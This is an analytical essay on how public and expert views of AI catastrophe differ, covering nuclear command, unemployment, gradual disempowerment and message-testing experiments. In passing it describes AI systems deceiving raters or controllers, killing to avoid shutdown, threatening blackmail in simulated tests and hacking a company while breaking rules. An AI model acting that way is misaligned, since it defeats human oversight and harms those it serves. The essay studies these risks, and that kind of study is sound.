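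Specialists doubt that an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous, and a conscious one might be friendly. *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* relies instead on the gap between what developers reward and what they want. Systems trained on human feedback mostly follow instructions today, but a much more capable one might earn better ratings by deceiving the raters. The deception would look like treachery, but it would result from the training rather than from the system becoming conscious.

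In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot went through what looked like an awakening, calling itself Sydney and becoming emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile. Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney as a personality pattern that models reproduce easily. Users' shared conversations and journalists' articles about them became training data for later models. Even unrelated models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, will take on the character after a few lines of prompting. The episode did little harm, but it suggests that training on stories about hostile machines can lead models to imitate them.

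Experts' language has also encouraged the popular image. In its open letter of March 2023, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the Future of Life Institute asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A reader could easily take that to describe a rival species.

Specialists also disagree about whether an AI would have to want people dead to cause human extinction. Vermeer argues that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, and he calls the AI that would carry them out "superevil". On his view, the popular story is right about the AI's intent and wrong mainly about how easily it would succeed. People who rely on instrumental convergence expect an AI to harm humans as a means to some other goal. The two positions are closer than they seem, because an AI that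 killed people only to avoid being switched off would probably stop once nobody could reach the switch. It would need a further reason to hunt down the last isolated community.

### An AI that launches the missiles

In films such as *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, a defence computer takes control of America's nuclear weapons. The modern version is easier to imagine because armed forces are putting AI into almost everything else. In this version, they eventually let AI decide when to launch, or an AI hacks into the launch systems.

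The United States and China have agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons, but the experts interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* consider this agreement only a starting point. A decision to launch is also less like pressing a button than films suggest. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes it as the end of a long process involving many linked systems. Leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, but if they plan to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, they may have only minutes.

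AI is entering the earlier parts of that process. Federation of American Scientists (2025), reporting on a series of expert workshops, found that nuclear command systems already use it, mostly for early warning and signals processing. Presenters worried little about AI in logistics or maintenance, or about results that people have time to check. They worried more about AI that supports rapid decisions and produces results nobody can verify. The United States is modernising its command systems, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects AI to affect how they process, verify and present warnings.

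The path to nuclear war that specialists fear most is a person believing a false alarm. In 1983 a new Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for a handful of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Chatham House notes that a neural network's reasoning is hard to explain, so a future officer in Petrov's position might have less information for judging whether an alarm is real.

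Such alarms deserve suspicion because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. Over a million days it would give about 1,000 false alarms and one true one. An officer who sees an alarm should therefore think it almost certainly false, even though the system is right on 99.9% of days. But an officer who has seen the system be right every day for two years may well assume the alarm is real.

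Researchers call this tendency to trust the machine "automation bias." The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists it first among the hazards, ahead of AI that generates false information and software that enemies can hack. The last hazard listed is that better detection could expose hidden missiles and submarines, and countries would then lose confidence that they could retaliate.

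Paul Slovic's research on dread helps to explain why people fear a machine takeover. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could contribute to a war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, overwhelming them with information and speeding up escalation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists illustrated the article with a giant robotic hand pointing at a person behind a desk, an image closer to the takeover story that Slovic and Lin argue against.

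Several trends make this kind of error more likely. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* warns that Russian hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons have left less time to check an alert than at any point since the Cold War. The conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues that AI advice may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. The evidence for such effects can only be indirect. At a workshop run by the European Leadership Network (2026), for example, military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers took part in a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. A simulation can reveal habits of judgement, but its participants know that no cities are in danger.

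Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, also repeat their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Petrov would not have had to make his decision if the warning system had been able to recognise sunlight on clouds. Most proposals therefore concern safeguards rather than a ban. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for international agreements that turn the principle of human control into working procedures.

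Specialists haven't entirely dismissed the film version. RAND's full report, as the Observatory summarises it, treats as serious risks both an AI that gains unauthorised control of nuclear systems and one that deceives the people in charge of those systems. RAND stops short of calling them extinction risks because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. That matters for classification but is a poor reason to worry less, since a nuclear war could still kill more people than any event in history.

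### Mass unemployment

In open surveys, people usually mention job loss as an ordinary hardship, but it has a catastrophic version. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. If AI could do nearly all mental work and robots could do the physical work, workers would have no other jobs to move to. Wages would disappear, people couldn't buy food, governments would lose their tax revenue, and order would break down.

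Specialists accept part of the popular fear that AI will replace workers. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising pay in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

The doubtful step is from lost wages to the collapse of society. An economy that could do without workers would be extremely productive, so governments would have plenty to redistribute. Suppose the American economy grew tenfold while workers' share of it fell from about 60% today to 6%. Workers as a group would earn as much as before, and taxing everyone else's income at about 6% and giving the money to workers would nearly double their income.

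*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys ways to offset falling wages and rising inequality. It treats an AI takeover as a separate, existential risk and assumes that people avoid it. An AI system that ignored property rights could seize the whole economy and leave people with no income, and no redistribution policy would then matter. On this view, people can survive mass unemployment as long as they still control the government and the machines.

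*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a route from unemployment to deprivation. Companies widely adopt capable AI, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper's precautions, managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, come late in this sequence. Unemployment would become lethal only if governments were unable or unwilling to take these steps, so the politics matter at least as much as the number of jobs lost.

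Unemployment could also do more damage in combination with other problems. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) asks whether disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks, accidents and easier access to weapons could interact to cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that no single actor dominates the world and no AI has limitless ambitions. For instance, a government already weakened by disinformation would find it harder to support millions of unemployed people. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out ways AI could help, such as better cyber defence.

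*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, similarly compares AI to the slow, uncertain cascades of a nuclear winter rather than the sudden blasts of a nuclear war. People who worry about AI's effect on their jobs may be closer to this view than people who expect a robot uprising.

### How dependence could become permanent

The most common concern in the open-ended answers that Pew collected was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, but specialists have tended to treat dependence on AI as a mild harm. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts ranked overreliance on AI twentieth of 24 risks by severity. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to rank it higher.

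Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why societies serve people at all. People can reliably buy coffee, for example, because many others grow, ship and brew it for pay, and buyers have money mainly because someone values their work. Nobody who supplies the coffee needs to care about the person drinking it. Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators need some support. Culture depends on people too, because a belief that destroys everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than voting or boycotts do, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

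AI could remove institutions' reasons to serve people without any machine seizing power. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to faster rivals that don't. Countries automate their armies and offices because their competitors do, and individuals turn to AI for patience and affection that other people can't always give. Each choice makes sense to the person who makes it, but together they make institutions need people less. The effects also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which bring looser laws and a friendlier culture, and these increase their profits.

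This argument also explains the loss of skills. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, students stop training for it and employers stop teaching it. The skill can therefore fade before AI can replace it, which makes replacement more necessary.

Most people who fear dependence on AI imagine that it will make them mentally lazy. *Gradual Disempowerment* instead argues that people could keep every skill and still lose their influence, because nobody would need to pay for those skills. A school that banned chatbots might preserve its pupils' writing skills without protecting their future bargaining power.

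Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but have less and less say over their economy, culture or government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment is much more likely to end in extinction, but either could be an existential catastrophe if nobody could reverse it.

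Their main historical parallel is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue rather than on its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, exaggerates the comparison by describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Most Saudis and Omanis live well by world standards, though they have little say in how their countries are run. The Gulf states are therefore better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

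Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to regulate companies and on voters to restrain governments can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend less on the companies but more on a state that no longer depends on its citizens.

### Arguments against gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment end with either a small group of people holding most of the power or familiar problems with misaligned AI. People would lose their wages and inequality might become extreme, but the richest would still be human, because some people would own companies, land and shares, and well-behaved AI systems could invest on their behalf. Governments could tax any money that AI systems earned for themselves.

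Davidson also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control. If their AI systems were honest, the systems would warn them of what was coming, and the group is small enough to reach an agreement. He thinks a world in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could improve those decisions, and that a slow problem gives people time to respond.

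Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for a concrete story in which every step seems plausible. One wondered what would stop a politician from winning an election by complaining that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues" to AI gods. One of the paper's writers conceded that it had not explained how gradual disempowerment relates to a takeover by AI. He expected the limits on AI systems' legal rights to be the first safeguard to fail, and said he was interested in the problem partly because it makes a takeover more likely.

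Specialists fault lay accounts for leaving out steps, so the missing story is a weakness. Davidson tries to supply one. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several competing blocs, and customers who gain an advantage by using AI systems with slightly wrong goals. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the idea that an AI's wishes matter as much as their own. Sellers offer assistants that flatter users and play down the danger. People who object use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though it still depends on AI that is somewhat misaligned.

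A sociological objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society breaks down. He argues that both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, as if societies would put up no meaningful opposition. History suggests that people form movements, resist inventions and change course. He expects conflict to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

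Large majorities tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, which is some evidence for Jedlička's view. But he doesn't claim that resistance would succeed or that the conflict would be harmless. Kulveit and colleagues could also answer that resistance works best while institutions still need the people who resist, since strikes hurt employers only if they can't replace the strikers.

Some specialists have moved towards the lay fear of dependence, but the debate does not show how many. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* expresses doubt that humans would survive such a transition for long and says its author knows of no good solution. Davidson thinks other dangers deserve more attention. He considers the centralisation of power a more likely outcome, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated it among the most severe risks.

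Better measurements could help settle the disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, and how much of what people watch and read comes from AI. If Davidson is right, human owners should keep most of the income and the final say even as wages fall, whereas if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's control over spending and decisions should shrink too, possibly while the economy booms and most people feel better off.

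## Experiments on what messages change

People usually take the danger of AI catastrophe slightly more seriously right after reading or hearing a warning about it. The size of the effect depends on who they are, what they already knew and how the researchers asked. Most experiments test whether a warning works at all. Only a few address the gap between public and expert ideas, because that requires comparing a warning that explains how a catastrophe could happen with one that doesn't.

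### Headlines about extinction

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. Participants read five headlines and their opening lines about extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone constant.

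The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by only 0.31 points, and this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple effects.

Reading about extinction mostly did not reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, as the critics would predict. That result did not recur in the larger third experiment, and in the first experiment the extinction headlines raised ratings of present harms.

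Whatever they read, participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents are "much more worried about present risks", but they mainly expected present harms more, which isn't quite the same as fearing them more. The questions covered what AI could do, how likely each outcome was and how significant it would be, and people rated catastrophes and present harms about equally significant. American voters in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, by contrast, thought existential harms would be far worse than others. Perhaps a ten-point scale of "significance" leaves too little room between mass unemployment and extinction, or people give lower scores to scenarios they find far-fetched on every question.

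*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, points out that the experiments also can't show whether talk of extinction diverts money or regulators' time. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

### Eighteen messages in competition

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans judge which messages would do most to get them involved, for example by putting their name to a petition or writing to a politician. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

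Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and worst or second worst in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend relationships as a theme, but the message test did not include it as a separate theme. They base this advice on a five-country poll in which 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

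Forced choices of this kind rank messages but do not show whether any of them works. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure beliefs before and after, so the last-place message might still persuade people and the top one might persuade nobody. They also tested only three messages per theme, and a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme.

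The paper comes from advocates who want to mobilise the public and who belong to the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no reason to want messages about it to fail, but they present the test as confirmation of a strategy they also defend on other grounds. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has shown these mechanisms at work in messages about AI.

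*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them because, by their own account, it raised public concern even though it was about mass death. They reply that many viewers in 1983 had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, extinction messages about AI may fail because people have no comparable event to think of, rather than because the subject is death. Such messages could then start to work after a bad enough incident.

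### An audience that came to hear about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on developing it largely unimpeded.

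The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from about 51% to 57%. More than half of the audience gave the same answer both times, while 29 people raised theirs and six lowered theirs. Newcomers' answers changed the most.

| Knowledge of the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
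| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The "experts" who lowered their estimates were just two people, so that row is weak evidence. The rest of the pattern makes sense, since people who have already heard an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

The audience was unusual because they had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had said so in 2024. There was no control group, and some people may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and any who left unimpressed would be missing from the results. Kestin and Soares analysed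 the survey themselves, so the speaker helped assess the effect of his own talk, though they acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

### How the question inflates the effect

After reading about AI's catastrophic risks for about three minutes, 79% of participants in a pilot experiment by Wilson said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, an hour of talk and discussion raised the risk estimates of only a third of the audience. Wilson's participants reported their own change of mind, and it is easy and polite to say that a text affected you. The Harvard result compares answers given before and after the event, so it doesn't rely on such reports, but it can miss shifts too small to move someone into the next answer range.

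Differences between sources are even harder to interpret. *AI x-risk in the news* measured concern on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after people saw a single news item, and concern rose by more than 2.5 points after an item from The Economist. The researchers suggest that trust in the outlet may explain the rise, but the items also differed in content.

Reading more doesn't guarantee a clearer picture of the danger. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans seven or eight pages of alarming material, including parts of the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened blackmail. Afterwards the readers had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence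 that testing could make AI safe. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI, even though much of the material was about that.

The study's design may explain this. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, and the later ones made stronger claims. For example, people judged beforehand whether AI might become harder to override, and afterwards whether humans might be unable to turn it off. The stronger wording could have hidden a real rise in belief. The questions about testing also changed, so the fall in confidence is uncertain too.

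Another 718 people in the study read neutral explanations of AI, and about half of them got versions that described it in human terms. This wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Content seems to matter more than wording, at least within one sitting.

### Why detail could help or hurt

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published support theory, which explains why the same event can seem more likely when someone describes it in more detail. On their account, people judge a description by the evidence it brings to mind, which Tversky and Koehler call its support. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, then

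judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually think of more evidence when a description names the parts of an event than when it names only the whole. In one study, students estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. When they were asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, their estimates added up to 73%.

Suppose someone has 5 units of support for "AI will cause a catastrophe" and 95 for "it won't". They put the probability at 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. They then read a message that names three routes, cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, and each route brings 4 units of support to mind. If these add up to 12 units in place of the original 5, the estimate rises to 12 / (12 + 95), or about 11%, although the reader has learned no new facts.

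This works because any one route would be enough, whereas the steps within a route all have to happen. If the same person reads a five-step account of the biological route and gives each step a 60% chance, provided that the earlier ones have happened, the route has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 8%. If they know some biology and give a novice only a 5% chance of producing a live virus, the probability drops to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05, or about 0.6%.

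Few readers multiply the probabilities of the steps, and someone who goes by how plausible the story feels may answer closer to 60% than to 8%. Someone who doubts one step may instead dismiss the danger altogether. A weak biological route doesn't weaken the case for cyberattacks, but a reader who has heard about only one route may take it for the whole argument.

A general warning avoids that problem because it contains no particular step to reject. But it also leaves sceptics' questions unanswered, such as the objector's question about how AI could cause extinction without a body. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

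### Comparisons of specific and general messages

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

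In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. With 500 people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3%. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, with labels such as "catastrophic tools" and "speed", followed by those about AI as a rival agent. The appeal to expert opinion, the most general of the warnings, did worst.

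That is only mild evidence that people respond better to a mechanism than to authority, because about 45 people read each argument and the dummy argument about music did better than two of the real ones. One reader suggested another reason the appeal to expert opinion failed. It quoted a 5% chance of extinction, while participants started from a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so the experts' figure may have lowered their estimates. Since the public often gives higher probabilities than experts do, quoting experts could reassure people.

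In the first of the four polls, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. Many of those who became less worried still said they found the argument fairly compelling. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

Field randomly assigned 87 AI professionals to read a vivid near-future scenario, one of two essays on the dangers of technology, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and found no significant difference in how far their opinions moved. With so few readers per text, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Field also asked the readers what they found implausible. Several objected to particular steps in the reasoning, such as extrapolating from a graph, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

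In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. This may mean that naming a specific means of killing people works better than warning of extinction in general. But weapons are also more familiar, and the test took place just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack.

Real events may be more convincing than either kind of argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August whose participants turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the research firm replaced the warnings with the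 story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of, and both groups began to find the catastrophic risks plausible.

Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, the scripts for the two rounds also differed in other ways, and neither round had a control group. The result is still interesting because the story described AI agents breaking rules and hacking a company, the early steps of a pathway that specialists worry about. The story also reminded participants of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so people can picture a danger as a film even when they accept it as real. However, the August script had itself acknowledged how much the subject sounds like Hollywood.

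Support for AI policies may not depend on worry about catastrophe. In the July round, participants backed six measures, including government testing and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they were worried. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of the specific measures.

The best-controlled evidence about detail concerns other risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 894 people to three groups. One group wrote a story with an AI system's help about how a cyberattack on satellites would disrupt their own lives, another read a ready-made scenario of such an attack, and the third used the same system to write about something unrelated. Those who wrote about the attack supported satellite security more than the readers did, by 0.54 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and more than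 those who wrote about something unrelated, by 0.67.

The difference between those two figures suggests that the ready-made scenario moved policy views by only about 0.13, even though it made the danger feel much closer. Detail alone evidently wasn't enough, but detail about the reader's own job and commute helped. In a parallel experiment with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding, however, the personal stories again made the issue feel closer but barely changed opinions. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a weaker result there because science funding is a more partisan subject. In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject, as at Harvard.

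Most people know little about the pathways to AI catastrophe that experts describe, which should make them easier to influence, but Democrats and Republicans have been moving apart on extinction from AI since 2023, which could limit what messages can change.

### What the experiments leave untested

Most of these researchers measured opinions in the same sitting as the message, so their results don't show whether the effects last a week. Small shifts after one article could fade, or they could add up as people see more articles. Hou and colleagues raise the possibility that the effects of human-like language add up, and this applies equally to warnings.

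There is less evidence about how messages change behaviour than about how they change opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which message would make them act, and people are poor judges of that. A stronger test would be to invite participants to sign a real petition or write to their representative, and count how many did. Polls show that far more people believe in the danger than treat it as a political priority, so a message could convince people of the danger without making it a political priority for them.

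Nearly all the participants lived in rich countries. Those in the main experiments were American, apart from some Britons in one of the Zurich studies, and Georgiadis studied American and Dutch audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues call for comparisons across the Global South, where different media and experience of technology could make other messages effective. A warning about hospitals losing power, for example, may mean something different to people who already live with power cuts.

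These experiments also measured agreement rather than understanding. Participants weren't asked after the message to explain, in their own words, how an AI catastrophe would happen. A lecture that greatly raised someone's estimate of the risk would count as a success in a before-and-after survey, even if that person still pictured robots.

A direct test of the central question would need at least four groups, each reading one of four texts: a general warning, the same warning with a list of routes, a single route explained step by step, or something unrelated. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two messages. The main AI Impacts poll had about 45 people per argument.

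## What communicators should do about the mismatches

Communicators have to decide what to say about AI catastrophe long before there is experimental evidence of what works, and they disagree about where to start. Some want to teach people the steps missing from their mental models, while others would begin with harms people already mention, such as job losses. Some think the case should not rest on any particular route to disaster. Others want experts to change their priorities in response to the public's.

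### Teach the missing steps

People can't judge a safeguard against a danger they don't picture, so some communicators follow the mental-models method and try to supply the steps missing from people's understanding of how the danger could arise.

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), wants to close what its founder, Andrea Miotti, described to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) as a "massive awareness gap." Over the previous decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. ControlAI now also pays for popular online videos, including a sponsored episode of the science series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

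In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she adds that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown. That fact weakens a common reason for dismissing the danger, the belief that AI will stay under control because people program it.

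An explainer could inform many people without changing how most of them vote, because better-informed people don't necessarily want more regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modelled how answers in a survey depended on one another. People who were interested in AI and looked for information knew more about the European Union's rules, but this knowledge did not translate directly into support for legal requirements. Support depended more on whether people thought the current rules went far enough, and on trust and perceived risk.

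However, someone can know that Europe regulates AI without understanding how AI could cause harm. Explaining the steps they are missing might also change how much risk they perceive, one of the factors that did matter in the study. So the study is a good reason to expect little from general awareness campaigns, but a weaker reason to give up on explaining how harm could happen.

### Start with the harms people already name

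Trippenbach and colleagues think talk of extinction doesn't mobilise people and that campaigners should begin with jobs, children and relationships. Existential risk came last in their message test, and they also cite Google searches. Up to September 2025, few people searched for "AI extinction", and almost nobody searched for "AI regulation" until stories about chatbots and teenage suicide appeared that August.

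Some people expect anger about everyday harms to produce laws that also protect against catastrophe. A law prompted by a child's death might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers. A government that had built the institutions to enforce that law could then look for larger dangers. They compare this to environmentalism, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

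Trippenbach and colleagues raise the best objection themselves. A campaign might stall at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving any government the ability to examine powerful models. It might also provoke opponents who dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. They answer that communicators should present each harm as evidence that AI needs testing, audits and liability rules, and keep campaigning after the first success. This plan is reasonable, but an inspector who can tell whether a chatbot encourages self-harm can't necessarily tell whether it would help someone grow a virus.

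Some everyday harms are also less effective as messages than polls suggest. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Engagious found that "AI is making people dumber" was a weak message because users didn't think it was happening to them, although they worried about children. Calling AI "dehumanizing" worked better. Loss of skills, the most common worry in Pew's open answers, may be something people mainly fear for others.

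Talk of extinction does mobilise some people. ControlAI asked British parliamentarians to back a statement that cites expert warnings of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Staffers and members who saw an early version said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But about one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers whom García Martínez briefed signed, and by February 2026 the campaign had more than 100 supporters in the UK's parliaments. ControlAI also says citizens have sent their representatives more than 195,000 messages supporting a ban on superintelligence.

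García Martínez is describing her own campaign, and lawmakers who accept a 45-minute briefing are not like voters who see an advertisement. But extinction warnings can now reach a mass audience. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon's post about his September resignation from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views.

Communicators can get attention and agreement more easily than they can make AI a priority. In 2023, 59% of Americans in Rethink Priorities' survey agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a YouGov poll in which 70% of voters agreed. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of voters in The Argument's June poll thought extinction from AI was likely and still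 left AI out of their top two issues. Messages about jobs and children may do more to raise the priority of AI among people who will never write to a politician about superintelligence, but that may not lead them to support the right policies.

### Leave the mechanism open

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a much smarter AI would defeat humanity by means that nobody can foresee. The website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this by comparison with chess in "Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?" An ordinary player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, because that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that Stockfish will win. Stockfish can work out more of what follows from the rules, so each move that surprises the player is evidence of a consequence the player missed. Stuart Russell (2023),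 a computer scientist, made a similar comparison before the US Senate.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells one detailed story of extinction, but its *Resources for Part II* warns that the story "isn't a prediction" and that readers shouldn't fix on one narrative. An example with invented figures shows why. If a story has five points at which events could equally well go either of two ways, there are 32 possible paths, each with a chance of about 3%. If 30 of them end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 94%, although any one path the storyteller picks will almost certainly be wrong. Finding a flaw in that path therefore shows little about the chance of disaster.

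The argument depends on whether 30 of the paths do end in disaster, and the chess comparison may not establish that. Chess players start with equal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that a program that could beat all the world's grandmasters together still can't overcome the loss of its queen. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal put the odds of beating Stockfish in an even game at one in 1.3 million, then tried to find out how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up to make the game fair. In a conflict with AI, people would start out controlling the power stations, the armies and the computers the AI runs on. The comparison also assumes that the opponents want incompatible things, which is one of the main points in dispute.

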